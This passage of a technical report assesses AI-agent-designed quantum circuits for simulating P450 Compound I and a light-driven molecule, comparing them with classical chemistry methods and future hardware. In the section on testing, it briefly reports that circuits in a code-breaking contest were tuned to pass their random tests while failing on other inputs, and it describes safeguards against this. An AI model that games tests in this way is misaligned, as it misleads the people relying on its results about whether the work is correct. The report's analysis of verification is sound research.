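| Baseline, 2026 | 2.2 × 10⁷ | 2.0 |
| Agents' circuit | 9.2 × 10⁶ | 2.4 |

By this measure, people achieved a factor of 3.3 in a little over four years, and the agents added a further factor of 2.4. That further gain would have taken about three years at the average human rate, or a year and a half at the faster rate between early 2025 and May 2026.

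The separation is imperfect, because how many gates a step needs depends partly on how the Hamiltonian is written. The sums of squares used since 2025, for example, make each step go through a square twice. People were also trying to reduce the total number of gates, and would have accepted a step with more gates in return for fewer steps. Still, the agents' result is better than the overall rate suggests, because they saved another factor of 2.4 in circuits that specialists had just improved.

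The restriction probably also held them back. In the fusion problem, where they had more freedom, they cut the number of steps by a factor of 12.8. Nobody has shown that a similar saving remains to be found for P450, but people found most of their savings in the same place.

### A short record for the light-driven molecule

Estimates for the 47-atom molecule have a much shorter history. Pocrnic and colleagues published the first in February 2026, with a Q·T of 6.77 × 10¹⁵. In August, Pocrnic and Motlagh proved a tighter bound that lowered that figure by a factor of 1.36, and the agents' circuit followed in November.

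One human improvement in six months is not enough to calculate a yearly rate. Even the agents' own part of the 8.22-fold reduction, a factor of about 3.9, looks large compared with that improvement.

I would expect a larger saving here than for P450 in any case, because hardly anyone had tried to improve this circuit.

Several groups had worked on the P450 model since 2022. The arcsin routine's 290-fold saving, the largest in the paper, is measured against a circuit from 2018.

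### AI systems that came before

AlphaTensor-Quantum, an earlier Google DeepMind system, treated the search for circuits with fewer T gates as a game. It turned the part of a circuit that needs T gates into a three-dimensional array of zeros and ones, then tried to write that array as a sum of as few simple arrays as possible, each corresponding to one T gate. The Quantum Insider's *Quantum Optimization Gets an AI Boost with AlphaTensor-Quantum* (2025) points out that fewer T gates would make large simulations of molecules more feasible. For the chemistry circuits, though, the system matched the best designs people had found.

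Language models began to play a major part in finding savings in 2026, and their first big test was in code-breaking. In March, researchers estimated what it would take to break the encryption that protects many cryptocurrencies. They kept their circuits secret but released the program that tested them, and others used it to run a public contest called ecdsa.fail. *Leveraging verifiable structure in quantum circuits to find more efficient compilations* (Khattar, Rubin and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 100 people took part, most with no background in quantum computing. They used AI coding agents to cut the number of Toffoli gates roughly in half.

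Three papers then appeared within about a week in October, shortly before Google's. In all three, AI agents propose circuits and a separate program evaluates them, but the papers differ in what the agents tried to improve and in how much the evaluation can guarantee.

### Claude's eight circuits

In *Discovering state-of-the-art quantum circuits with large language models*, Gu, Kemeny and colleagues (2026) gave Anthropic's model Claude eight tasks from chemistry, numerical computation, optimization, quantum simulation and number theory. In seven of them, Claude's circuits used both fewer Toffoli gates and fewer qubits than the best published ones. Anthropic says some of the improvements were tenfold or more.

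The eighth task was modular division (division in the arithmetic of remainders), which attacks on encryption need. A quantum circuit can't simply discard its intermediate results, and recording every choice it makes takes up qubits. Claude's circuit recomputes some of those choices later from the numbers it still holds, instead of storing them. This made a known classical method practical on a quantum computer for the first time.

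People described each task in ordinary language and built the program that checks and scores the circuits. Claude wrote its circuits in Python, received the errors and the score, and tried again. 林 reports in *Claude提出新量子電路，如何省下計算過程的「草稿」？* (2026) that one task, adding points on an elliptic curve, ran for about 53 hours, during which people occasionally asked Claude to explore more widely. The score was the number of Toffoli gates multiplied by the number of qubits, which is the same as Google's measure except for the factor of four.

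All eight targets are building blocks that many algorithms share, whereas Google's two chemistry targets are complete calculations for particular molecules. A tenfold saving on a building block can be worth more or less than Google's 2.49-fold saving, depending on where it's used. In the baseline for the 47-atom molecule, computing 1/r takes about 19,800 of the 90,000 T gates in each step. A tenfold saving on that routine would leave about 72,200, reducing the T gates for the whole simulation by a factor of only 1.25. In the P450 baseline, supplying the angles and rotating the orbitals takes 82% of the T gates, and a tenfold saving there would reduce the T gates in each step by a factor of almost four.

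### What testing can guarantee

The judging programs rely on a method that works only for what Khattar and colleagues call kickmix circuits. An ordinary computer can follow these from start to finish, as it could the first arcsin circuits that Google's agents designed. Much of the arithmetic in quantum algorithms consists of kickmix circuits, though the algorithms as a whole do not.

The computer usually can't try every input, so it tests a random sample. A search can therefore end up with a circuit that works on the test inputs but fails on others. Crichigno and Flammia (2026) note in *Automating quantum circuit optimization with AI agents* that circuits in the code-breaking contest had been tuned to their tests in this way. Khattar's team guards against this by calculating the test inputs from the submitted file and a secret number, so changing even one byte of the circuit produces a completely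 new set of tests.

Passing 10,240 random tests without a failure shows, with near certainty, that the circuit fails on at most 1% of inputs. With 102,400 tests, the limit is 0.1%. But a quantum computer runs the circuit on a superposition of inputs, and the error in the resulting state can be larger than the failure rate. Khattar and colleagues prove that if the circuit fails on a share ε of inputs, the final state can be off by as much as 2√ε. For ε = 0.1%, that is about 0.06.

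An error of 0.06 would be far too large for the 47-atom simulation, which allows only about three billionths per step. Guaranteeing that accuracy by random testing would require an ε of about 2 × 10⁻¹⁸, which takes around 4 × 10¹⁹ tests without a failure. Most circuits that pass the tests are probably much more accurate than this worst case, but a Lean proof doesn't depend on that assumption.

Testing every input avoids the problem when there are few enough of them. Khattar's team did this for a routine that computes 1/√x, running each of the 3,133,452 possible inputs 64 times. They repeated the runs because the circuit makes measurements along the way and has to work whatever the results.

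### Encodings, layouts and small circuits

Crichigno and Flammia, of the quantum software company Phasecraft, chose problems where a program can check every answer exactly. They had an AI agent build this program in discussion with a researcher, who approved the formulation of the problem and the result. Before the search began, the checker had to handle a case with a known solution, reject a set of deliberately broken answers and, where possible, reproduce published results.

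None of their three problems involves a molecule. The closest to chemistry concerns electron-like particles without spin moving on a lattice. Exchanging two electrons reverses the sign of their state, and qubits don't do this by themselves, so a simulation needs an encoding that keeps track of the signs. The oldest encoding, Jordan–Wigner, numbers the sites in a line, and moving a particle between two sites involves the qubits for those sites and every qubit in between. On a lattice 15 sites wide, numbered row by row, moving a particle to the site directly below involves 16 qubits.

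The agents looked for encodings that involve fewer qubits. They began with a tree-shaped encoding that follows the lattice, so that neighbouring sites share most of their operations, which cancel out. They then modified the encoding by choosing an operation P from the same family and multiplying by P every operation whose order relative to P matters. This keeps all the sign rules intact, so the agents could try as many choices of P as they liked. For 225 sites, the number of qubits involved, summed over all the terms of the Hamiltonian, fell by 37%, from 17,025 to 10,749. The totals were up to 23% lower than those from the best published optimizer.

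The second problem was to arrange a simulation on a chip where only neighbouring qubits can interact. The circuit has to swap qubits to bring together the ones that need to interact. The agents removed 73% of these swaps on a 64-qubit grid. In the third problem, they removed up to 66% of the CNOT gates from a type of eight-qubit circuit.

These percentages are barely comparable with Google's, because swaps and CNOTs are Clifford gates, which Q·T doesn't count. A circuit could lose 73% of its swaps and have the same Q·T. The savings found by Phasecraft's agents matter instead on early machines without full error correction, where every two-qubit gate risks an error.

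The problems found while building the checkers are the most useful part of the study for judging Google's results. One early checker would have accepted circuits that skipped their clean-up and so used half the resources they should. An attempt to reproduce a published table exposed two mistakes in another checker, and then a problem in the table itself. The table gave a best total of 237 for the Jordan–Wigner encoding on a 3 × 3 lattice, but a check of all 362,880 ways of numbering the sites showed that the best is 201. For the chip layouts, a simple rule beat the published reference before any agent had started, so the 73% is partly due to a weak reference.

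Reproducing the published norm in the same way would probably have exposed the likely unit error in Google's baseline for the 47-atom molecule.

### Which results can be compared?

No complete calculation appears in more than one of these projects, so nobody can yet say which AI system designs the best chemistry circuits. Side by side, they look like this:

| Project | Closest target to chemistry | Reported saving | How answers are checked | What people did |
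|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gu and colleagues | Building blocks, some from chemistry | Fewer Toffoli gates and qubits in seven of eight tasks | Automated tests, with a few failures allowed in some tasks | Wrote the tasks and the tests, gave occasional prompts |
| Crichigno and Flammia | Electron-like particles on a lattice | 37% for the encoding | Exact check of every answer | Approved the problem and the checker |
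| Shirobokov and colleagues | Two complete molecular calculations | 8.22-fold and 2.49-fold | Lean proof | Wrote the specifications and chose the baselines |

The closest match to Google's P450 circuit is one of three problems in a public Kaggle contest, which Khattar and colleagues at Google launched in their October paper with $150,000 in prizes. The problem concerns FeMoco, the cluster that Reiher's team studied in 2017. FeMoco's Hamiltonian is compressed in the same way as P450's, and contestants have to improve the same two parts of the circuit, the table lookups and the orbital rotations.

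This makes it a natural place to try the agents' best idea for P450, which is to supply angles from a one-hot register. That takes only ANDs and CNOTs, which the contest's simulator can handle. It is less clear whether the idea would save anything, because a molecule with more orbital vectors needs a larger register.

The agents' best idea for the 47-atom molecule wouldn't work for the contest's 1/√x problem, although both compute the inverse of a distance. Their method gets 1/r only as an average over the branches of a superposition. The contest rules forbid superpositions inside the circuit and require the phase to be correct to about one part in 17 million for every input. The contest's reference circuit uses the equivalent of about 32,000 T gates and the agents' routine uses 3,060, but these counts aren't directly comparable because the two circuits perform different tasks.

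### Newer circuits

A newer chemistry circuit appeared on 24 November, a day after Google's announcement. idw's *New Quantum Circuit Design Reduces Resources Required for Quantum Chemistry Algorithms* (2026) describes a way to perform a double-qubit excitation with fewer CNOT gates. This operation exchanges the states 0011 and 1100 of four qubits, so it can represent two electrons moving between orbitals. The new circuit uses 12 CNOT gates and 13 single-qubit gates. Because its main saving is in CNOTs, it can't be ranked against the P450 or 47-atom circuits either.

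The FeMoco contest may produce a direct challenge to Google's methods. Khattar's team say that their AI agents have already improved significantly on the published baselines. They have kept the improved circuits secret so far, but have published a digital fingerprint of each file so anyone can confirm that the circuits they release at the end of the contest are the ones they had in October.

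## What would these simulations tell chemists that classical computers cannot?

So far, these simulations would add very little to what classical computers can tell chemists about P450. The new circuit would calculate energies for a 58-orbital model of Compound I to within 1 millihartree (mHa), but a classical method has already estimated the important ones more precisely. The 47-atom simulation is more likely to tell chemists something new, because classical methods can simulate such a molecule only by approximating how its electrons and nuclei move together.

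### A benchmark that fits on one server

Density functional theory can't settle the order of Compound I's spin states because different versions of it give different orders. DMRG does much better. *Parallel implementation of the Density Matrix Renormalization Group method* (Menczer, van Damme and colleagues, 2024) applies DMRG to the same 58-orbital model that Google's agents worked on.

DMRG places the orbitals in a line and stores a table of numbers for each one, instead of an amplitude for every arrangement of the electrons. Neighbouring tables share an index, and the number of values it can take, called the bond dimension, limits how strongly the two sides of the line can be entangled. The largest P450 runs used the equivalent of about 11,000 values, so the tables hold at most 28 billion numbers, while the full list of amplitudes would have about 4 × 10³³. The method improves one table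 at a time, sweeping back and forth until the energy stops falling. Chemists repeat the calculation with larger bond dimensions and fit a curve to the results to estimate the energy at unlimited bond dimension.

The doublet and quartet energies differed by about 0.1 mHa, with an error of roughly 0.01 mHa from the limited bond dimension. The calculations ran on a single server with eight Nvidia H100 graphics processors, about 80 times as fast as on a 128-core machine without graphics processors. Menczer and colleagues say that typical DMRG calculations now take a few hours instead of many days. Two years earlier, Goings and colleagues had estimated that this model would take about 37,000 processor hours, or a month of elapsed time, and might still not converge.

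Shirobokov and colleagues accept that DMRG now converges for the 58 orbitals. That is probably right for the doublet and quartet, but less certain for the sextet. In *The Price of Quantum Advantage in Computational Chemistry*, Koh, Gratsea and colleagues (2026) recalculated the sextet in smaller models of Compound I and found energies below Menczer's by 31.8 mHa with 23 orbitals, 22.1 mHa with 31 and 7.4 mHa with 41. Their method cannot give an energy below the true one, so Menczer's values must have been too high by at least those amounts.

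The cause was a false floor. When Koh's team ran DMRG themselves, the result depended on the starting state. One run sat 22.6 mHa too high while its energy changed by less than a ten-billionth of a hartree per sweep, which looks like perfect convergence. (It escaped only when they raised the bond dimension.)

These errors concern the sextet, which matters less for Compound I's chemistry than the doublet and quartet. An independent check of the 58-orbital energies would still be useful, but Koh's attempt wasn't precise enough to provide one. Koh's sextet calculation still had an estimated 12.6 mHa of energy to recover when it stopped.

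### Why the spin order is still unknown

Even a perfect answer for 58 orbitals would not settle the chemical question, because the model leaves out most of the orbitals. Electrons avoid each other partly by briefly occupying high-energy orbitals. Each of these moves lowers the energy only slightly, but there are many of them. Chemists call their total effect dynamic correlation, and a 58-orbital active space captures only part of it.

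The missing dynamic correlation matters because it differs between spin states. The exclusion principle already keeps electrons with the same spin apart, so correlation lowers their energy less, and high-spin states usually have less dynamic correlation than low-spin ones. A difference of more than 0.1 mHa is enough to determine which state is lower in energy.

Goings and colleagues tried to add the missing part with NEVPT2, a standard correction. In their 43-orbital model, DMRG had put the doublet 0.03 mHa below the quartet and the sextet about 68 mHa above both. In some of the active spaces tested, the correction shifted the sextet by tens of millihartree, from the highest energy to the lowest. They concluded that NEVPT2 can't resolve the doublet and quartet, and that no practical calculation could tell a real effect from an artefact of the approximations.

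The same trouble appears in iron porphyrin, which has Compound I's iron and ring but not its oxygen and sulphur. In *Multireference Second-Order Perturbation Theories Based on Iterative Configuration Interaction with Selection* (2026), the gap between its triplet and quintet states moves above and below zero as the active space changes. The choice of orbitals matters as well as their number. *Orbital optimization of large active spaces via AI-accelerators* (2025) reports a test in which better orbitals lowered the energy by 182 mHa, but another method was still needed to add dynamic correlation.

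A run of Google's circuit at the specified tolerance would not settle the order even within the model, let alone in the enzyme. A chemist would have to subtract two energies, and if each has an independent error of 1 mHa, the difference has an error of about 1.4 mHa, more than ten times the gap. The compressed Hamiltonian would soon limit a more precise run, because its error may not fully cancel in the subtraction.

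The order may not matter much either. A gap of 0.1 mHa is far below the thermal energy, so both states would be common in the enzyme whichever is lower. The order becomes important if the missing orbitals or the surrounding protein widen the gap to several millihartree.

Shirobokov and colleagues reply that the 58-orbital model is the standard benchmark for quantum algorithms, and that their improvements carry over to the larger active spaces that could resolve the order. This is plausible, since a larger model would use the same kind of walk step, but they give no circuit for a larger model. The best improvement depends on a close balance between the qubits it adds and those it removes, and someone would have to work out that balance again for the larger model.

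A model of Compound I with nearly all its orbitals would have about 500. Goings and colleagues estimate that simulating it would take roughly 9,000 logical qubits and 1.5 trillion Toffoli gates, although newer algorithms would lower both. Keeping to 58 orbitals and correcting for the rest is not easy either, because corrections such as NEVPT2 need detailed tables of how electrons in different orbitals influence one another. DMRG supplies these tables, but phase estimation gives only an energy.

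### Following nuclei without a quantum computer

For light-driven reactions, the usual classical method is surface hopping. It treats the electrons with quantum mechanics and the nuclei as ordinary moving balls:

1. Choose starting positions and speeds for the nuclei, and put the molecule on the energy surface of an excited state.
2. Calculate the forces at those positions and move the nuclei for a fraction of a femtosecond.
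3. Update the amplitudes of the electronic states, and let the molecule jump at random to another surface, with a higher chance if amplitude is flowing there quickly.
4. Continue until the reaction is over, then start again from other positions, usually hundreds of times.

The predicted yield of each product is the share of runs that end in it. The method needs forces only at positions the nuclei reach, so chemists can follow molecules with dozens of atoms for thousands of femtoseconds.

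Surface hopping moves nuclei as classical particles, so they can't tunnel. A real proton with 0.2 electronvolts too little energy to climb over a flat-topped barrier half an ångström wide has about a 1 in 18,000 chance of tunnelling through on each attempt. In a molecule, it can make an attempt roughly every ten femtoseconds. For deuterium, which is twice as heavy, the chance is about 1 in a million. Surface hopping gives zero for both. Chemists can add a tunnelling correction, but they then have to guess the path the proton takes.

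Superpositions of two electronic states cause a subtler problem. In a real molecule, the two parts of the superposition soon drift apart and stop interfering. Surface hopping uses only one set of nuclear positions per run, so the amplitudes for both states follow the same path and keep interfering for too long. Various corrections reduce the error, but they are rules of thumb. Shirobokov and colleagues give the method's weaknesses in handling tunnelling and superposed states as the reason to treat the nuclei with quantum mechanics.

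Classical computers can do that too, for small molecules. The direct approach puts the nuclei's wavefunction on a grid. The 47-atom molecule has 135 independent vibrations, so a grid with ten points for each would need 10¹³⁵ amplitudes. MCTDH (multiconfiguration time-dependent Hartree) needs fewer because it describes each vibration with a small set of functions that change as the molecule moves. Chemists used it in the 1990s to follow all 24 vibrations of pyrazine, a ring-shaped molecule of ten atoms. It works best when someone has already fitted simple formulas to the energy surfaces, which is hard when the nuclei travel far.

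A full quantum simulation would need no surfaces, no jumping rule and no tunnelling correction. It could show whether the two protons in the 47-atom molecule move together or one after the other, and whether they tunnel. It would also give theorists something they lack for molecules of this size, a reference for testing surface hopping. Google's paper doesn't include a comparison, so the size of surface hopping's error for this molecule is unknown.

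The specified run lasts one femtosecond, which is much too short for any of this. A hydrogen atom bonded to oxygen or nitrogen completes only about a tenth of a vibration in that time. Following the reaction for 100 femtoseconds would take about 100 times as many T gates, or 10¹³. Each run also yields only one measurement of where the particles are. If the protons have moved in 30% of cases, estimating that share to within one percentage point takes about 2,100 runs. Preparing the starting state should add little computation. Shirobokov and colleagues cite an estimate that the time evolution needs orders of magnitude more.

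### Does ground-state chemistry need a quantum computer?

*Mind the gaps* (Eisert and Preskill, 2025) sets three conditions for a useful quantum application. It must run efficiently on a quantum computer, there must be a persuasive argument that every classical method takes much longer, and somebody must want the answer. Most of the dispute in chemistry is about the second condition.

The best-known test case for quantum computing in chemistry is FeMoco, the iron–molybdenum cluster in the enzyme that makes ammonia. *The electronic complexity of the ground-state of the FeMo cofactor of nitrogenase* (2018) reported that the first 54-orbital model didn't represent the real cluster's ground state, and that modest classical resources were enough to calculate the model's energy. It proposed a harder model with 76 orbitals, which became the new standard.

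This January, Zhai, Li and colleagues (2026) showed that classical computers could handle that problem too. Their paper, *Classical computational simulation of the FeMo-cofactor model to chemical accuracy*, estimated its ground-state energy to within about 2 mHa. They recognised that FeMoco has a huge number of competing states, but that each is fairly simple. The spins on its seven iron atoms can be arranged in 35 ways, and placing the remaining electrons gives 78,750 starting configurations. The team ranked these with less demanding computational methods, kept the best few, and applied the more demanding methods only to those.

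Two methods, DMRG and coupled cluster theory, then gave energy estimates 1 millihartree apart. The DMRG calculations took about 2.8 million processor-core hours. Frontier, one of the largest supercomputers, would ideally do that work in under a minute, compared with 8.6 hours in a recent estimate for a quantum computer.

The weakness of the DMRG result is that it relies on extrapolation. The lowest energy DMRG reached was 14 mHa above the final estimate, which came from a fitted curve. Reaching chemical accuracy without the curve would take about 4 billion core hours, or 23 hours of ideal time on Frontier. A quantum computer could check the answer directly, which would be valuable, but less so than solving a problem that no other method can. Other classical methods are not yet accurate enough. In *Can phaseless auxiliary-field quantum Monte Carlo with broken symmetry trials describe iron-sulfur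 clusters?* (2026), the most accurate version of the method missed FeMoco's energy by about 30 mHa.

A more general doubt concerns the starting state. The less it resembles the ground state, the more runs phase estimation needs. Suppose a molecule has many separate difficult parts, and the starting state gives a 90% chance of finding the right state in each. The chance of finding the right state in all of them is 35% with 10 parts and about 0.5% with 50, so the larger molecule would need about 200 runs. A better classical calculation can supply a better starting state, but when it does, it can often estimate the molecule's energy too. *What is a good use case for quantum computers?* (2025) summarizes the sceptics' conclusion that an exponential advantage is unlikely across most of chemistry, but a more modest speed-up is realistic.

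Starting states aren't a serious obstacle for the two famous benchmarks, Compound I and FeMoco. Goings and colleagues found that the best simple starting state for Compound I loses only about half its overlap with the ground state as the model grows from 5 orbitals to 42. Zhai and colleagues found an overlap of up to 0.45 for FeMoco, so phase estimation would need only a handful of runs. High overlap makes phase estimation easier, but it also helps explain why classical methods can handle these molecules.

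A modest speed-up has to justify the cost of using a quantum computer. Koh and colleagues calculated the hourly price below which a quantum computer would be cheaper than a classical one. They assumed a trapped-ion machine running the 2025 algorithm that Google's agents later improved.

| Model | Orbitals | Break-even price per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Cluster of four iron and four sulphur atoms | 36 | about $170 |
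| P450 Compound I, sextet | 58 | below $1,388 |
| FeMoco | 76 | $721 to $12,114 |
| Ruthenium catalyst | 100 | about $0.11 |
| Ruthenium catalyst, larger model | 150 | $1,388 |

Their reference price is $7,000 an hour, which is what a 36-qubit machine costs today, so it is generous to a future machine with millions of qubits. At that price, one P450 run costs about $146,000, while a classical calculation of similar accuracy should cost less than $29,000. The agents' circuit has a third fewer T gates than the one Koh's team priced. If the running time falls by the same proportion, the quantum figure drops to about $97,000, which doesn't change the outcome. (The comparison is for the sextet. The doublet and quartet tend to be harder for the classical method.)

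The table also shows that size is a poor guide to difficulty. The 36-orbital cluster is far harder for a classical computer than the 100-orbital catalyst. This makes any general size threshold doubtful. *Towards Quantum Advantage in Chemistry* (Genin et al., 2025) proposes one based on running an algorithm designed for quantum computers on classical processors, which could handle light-emitting iridium and platinum compounds up to about 200 logical qubits. The P450 and FeMoco models fall below that threshold, needing only 116 and 152 qubits for their electrons, but they are different kinds of molecule from the compounds tested.

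Those who expect a quantum advantage look to larger molecules with many strongly entangled electrons. Goings and colleagues argued in 2022 that the computation DMRG needs for systems like Compound I grows exponentially, though slowly, and that systems much larger than 58 orbitals would quickly become intractable. Menczer and colleagues expect calculations on well over 100 orbitals to finish within hours. Both can be right, because the bond dimension needed for a given accuracy varies widely between molecules. So far, though, classical methods have kept catching up on the examples chosen as too hard for them.

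The theoretical case for dynamics is stronger. *Fault-tolerant quantum algorithms for quantum molecular systems* (2025) notes that simulating motion under a general Hamiltonian is among the hardest problems a quantum computer can solve. If an ordinary computer could do it efficiently, it could also efficiently do everything else a quantum computer can, including factoring large numbers. Few experts believe this is possible. There is no comparable argument for typical ground states. Some of the critics, Koh and colleagues, also suggest looking beyond ground-state energies and give electron dynamics as an example.

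However, this argument covers only the worst case. Some Hamiltonians produce motions that no classical computer can simulate, but the first 100 femtoseconds of one dye-like molecule may not be among them. Chemists also usually want a yield or a rate rather than the full wavefunction, and a rough method may get those right. So the 47-atom molecule comes closer than P450 to meeting Eisert and Preskill's second condition, but nobody has yet made the persuasive argument for this molecule in particular.

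### What a drug designer would still need

A drug designer wants to know which part of a new molecule the enzyme will attack, how fast, and whether the product is toxic. Even if a quantum computer calculated the exact energy levels of Compound I, the designer could not determine any of these from the enzyme's energy levels alone.

The speed of a reaction depends on its barrier, the extra energy needed to reach the highest point on the path from the starting materials to the product. Calculating the barrier requires the energy at that highest point, with the drug in place, as well as at the start. A drug may have ten places where the oxygen could go in, each with one barrier for the doublet and another for the quartet. Chemists would then need 22 energies, 20 for the barrier tops and two for the starting points, from a larger model that includes part of the drug.

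The benchmark model comes from an X-ray structure of CYP3A4, the P450 enzyme that processes about half of all marketed drugs, but it keeps only the parts attached to the iron and leaves out the rest of the protein. Those surroundings matter because small changes in them alter Compound I's spin state, which is why chemists sometimes call it a chameleon. The real enzyme also has a flexible pocket that can hold more than one drug molecule at a time. How a drug sits in this pocket determines which of the drug's atoms come near the oxygen, and chemists need classical simulations of thousands of moving atoms to work that out.

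Chemists usually combine the two by treating the reactive centre with quantum mechanics and the rest of the protein with simpler classical forces, then averaging over many snapshots of the moving protein. With 100 snapshots, the 22 energies become 2,200. At Koh's estimate of 0.87 days per run, that is more than five years of machine time for one drug, not counting repeated runs or the larger model. A more efficient circuit would shorten all 2,200 runs, but a designer with hundreds of candidate molecules needs answers in hours.

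Much of the work may not need a quantum computer. Goings and colleagues examined four stages of the enzyme, which were its resting, empty and inhibitor-blocked states, and Compound I. Standard classical methods could describe the first three, and only Compound I was difficult. It is therefore easier to predict whether a drug will block the enzyme than how the enzyme will break it down. But the reaction cycle has at least eight intermediates, and comparing their energies reliably means treating all of them as carefully as the hardest one.

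A few very accurate energies could still be useful as reference points. Zhai and colleagues propose using accurate classical calculations of FeMoco to train machine-learning models fast enough to follow a whole reaction inside the protein. A quantum computer could supply the same kind of data for P450 at the few geometries where classical methods disagree.

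## Which molecules are now closer to being simulated, and on what machine?

Of the two molecules, the P450 model is much closer to being simulated on a machine that someone might build. A future surface-code machine with about a million physical qubits could run the calculation in a few hours. Simulating one femtosecond of the 47-atom molecule would take about a week on a machine with several million physical qubits, and chemists would need far more than one femtosecond.

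### Three classes of machine

Shirobokov and colleagues compare their circuits with three classes of future machine. Early error-corrected machines should manage about a million operations in total. The limits for the larger classes are ranges because published estimates differ:

| Class | Logical qubits | T gates |
|---|---|---|
| Medium-term | 500 to 2,000 (midpoint 1,000) | 3 × 10⁸ to 3 × 10⁹ (midpoint 10⁹) |
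| Application-scale | 5,000 to 20,000 (midpoint 10,000) | 3 × 10¹⁰ to 3 × 10¹¹ (midpoint 10¹¹) |

The baseline P450 circuit, with 481 logical qubits and 2.26 × 10⁹ T gates, was already within the medium-term range. The agents' new circuit stays in that class but fits more of its machines. It has 333 logical qubits, fewer than the smallest medium-term machine, and 1.31 × 10⁹ T gates, about 30% above the midpoint of the medium-term range. On a logarithmic scale, the baseline fits only machines in the top eighth of the T-gate range, while the new circuit fits those in roughly the top third.

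The 47-atom molecule did change class. Its baseline circuit needs 8.0 × 10¹¹ T gates, nearly three times the highest application-scale limit, and the new circuit needs 1.0 × 10¹¹, the application-scale midpoint. But the baseline figure probably contains a unit error, and correcting it would lower the count to about 3.8 × 10¹¹, only slightly above the highest limit.

The 47-atom circuit is also at the midpoint only because the specified run lasts one femtosecond. The most capable application-scale machine could simulate the molecule for only about three femtoseconds, and a 100-femtosecond run would need more than 30 times that machine's limit.

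These machine classes are a rough guide at best, because they partly reflect the problems researchers hope to solve. The paper lists P450 as a typical problem for medium-term machines and the 47-atom molecule as one for application-scale machines. It gives no dates for either class.

Early machines could not run either circuit. Counting T gates alone, the P450 circuit needs about 1,300 times as many operations as such a machine could perform, and the circuit for the 47-atom molecule needs 100,000 times as many.

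### How long would a run take?

Each T gate ends with a measurement. The machine must read the result, check it for errors and decide whether to apply a correction before starting the next gate that depends on it. *A Denser Planar Surface Code* (Low, Huggins and colleagues, 2026) assumes that this takes 10 microseconds on a future machine with superconducting qubits. At one T gate every 10 microseconds, the P450 circuit would run for 3.6 hours and the 47-atom circuit for 11.6 days.

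They also plot running times at 25 microseconds per Toffoli gate. This rate is somewhat faster, because nearly all the T gates in both new circuits come from Toffoli gates, which use four T gates each.

Trapped-ion machines are slower. Koh and colleagues assume that each round of error checks takes 100 microseconds, compared with 1 microsecond in the estimates by Low and colleagues. The trapped-ion design makes up some of the difference by performing a Toffoli gate every one or two rounds. Koh and colleagues estimate that the 2025 version of the P450 circuit would take 0.87 days, or about 153 microseconds per Toffoli gate.

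| Assumed rate | P450, one run | 47 atoms, 1 femtosecond | 47 atoms, 100 femtoseconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 microseconds per T gate | 3.6 hours | 11.6 days | 3.2 years |
| 25 microseconds per Toffoli | 2.3 hours | 7.3 days | 2.0 years |
| 153 microseconds per Toffoli (trapped ions) | 14 hours | 44 days | 12 years |

A machine that performs many gates at once could be faster than any of these, but it would need more qubits.

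### How many physical qubits?

The surface code stores a logical qubit in a square patch of physical qubits. The patch's distance, d, is the smallest number of physical errors that can change the stored information undetected, and a patch uses about 2d² physical qubits. Low and colleagues assume that one physical gate in a thousand fails, and at that rate each increase of one in d makes a stored qubit about four times as reliable. Their chemistry circuits need distances of 20 to 27, or roughly 800 to 1,460 physical qubits per patch.

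The layouts save space by storing logical qubits according to how often the circuit uses them. Rarely used qubits go into "cold storage", which can pack them up to 4.5 times as densely as ordinary patches but is slow to access. Qubits in regular use go into faster "hot storage", and ordinary patches are kept to a small computing area where the gates are performed. In the smallest layout for P450, a cold qubit takes about 470 physical qubits and a patch in the computing area takes about 1,150.

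Here are four of their layouts for the P450 model, using circuits from before the agents' work:

| Physical qubits | Expected running time | Toffoli gates |
|---|---|---|
| 97,000 | 27 days | 7.0 × 10⁹ |
| 223,000 | 23 hours | 2.1 × 10⁹ |
| 614,000 | 3.7 hours | 7.0 × 10⁸ |
| 1,029,000 | 1.9 hours | 7.0 × 10⁸ |

The smallest machine is slow because it has room for only one magic-state factory and must repeat the table lookups many times, since it can hold only a few digits of the rotation angles at a time. Going from 97,000 to 223,000 qubits makes the run 29 times as fast.

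The agents' circuit has no such layout yet, because Shirobokov and colleagues leave error-correcting codes and qubit placement to future work. A rule of thumb that Low and colleagues describe allows 1.5 patches for each logical qubit, to leave room for moving information around, plus at least 324 patches of workspace and the factories. By this rough estimate, the new P450 circuit with five factories would need about 900 patches, or about 1.1 million physical qubits at distance 25, for a run of 2.3 hours.

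This is no better than the last row of the table, even though the agents' circuit has fewer than half as many Toffoli gates. The rule of thumb is crude, and the layouts in the table were carefully optimized, so the comparison mostly shows how much layout matters. If someone optimized the new circuit as carefully and the whole factor of 2.49 carried over, the run would take about 0.8 million qubit-hours instead of 1.9 million.

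The full saving may not carry over to a physical machine, because the new circuit saves T gates partly by using many more CNOTs, which Q·T doesn't count. For each digit of an angle, the circuit computes three sums, each over a different selection of the 145 one-hot qubits. A walk step has 228 rotations with 13 digits each, which makes about 8,900 sums. On a surface-code machine, each sum takes a joint measurement lasting about 25 microseconds. Done one at a time, the sums would add 2.9 hours to the run, more than the Toffoli gates take. (Table lookups use CNOTs too, but Low and colleagues have already found an efficient layout for those.) With enough space, the machine could do several sums at once or overlap them with Toffoli gates, but no one has worked this out yet, so the physical saving for P450 is uncertain.

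For the 47-atom molecule, the same rule of thumb gives about 9,400 patches. The run is longer and has more qubits that can fail, so it needs a distance of about 29, which brings the total to 16 million physical qubits. Moving the 5,616 qubits that hold the particles' coordinates into cold storage would reduce this to about 4.4 million, but cold storage suits this circuit less well than the P450 circuit, which accesses its stored electrons only a few hundred times in each walk step. The 47-atom circuit has to go through the coordinates of all 234 particles in every step, so slow storage would make the run longer.

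The P450 figures have their own uncertainties. Low and colleagues simulated their codes only up to distance 18 and extrapolated to the larger distances required. They also assumed an ideal decoder for part of the storage and laid out much of the circuit by hand. They call their estimates qualitatively accurate and expect further work to lower them.

### What the published figures leave out

The published T-gate counts cover a single run. A chemist would also have to prepare the starting state, repeat the run and extract an answer.

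Preparing the state is probably the smallest of these. For P450, a natural choice is the combination of 3,000 electron arrangements that Shirobokov and colleagues used to bound the ground-state energy. Even if each arrangement took 1,000 T gates to prepare, the total would be 3 million T gates, about 0.2% of the run.

The number of runs matters more. If the ground state makes up a quarter of the starting state's weight, it takes four runs on average to see the ground-state energy, but 16 for a 99% chance of seeing it at least once. At 2.3 to 3.6 hours each, 16 runs take between 1.5 and 2.5 days.

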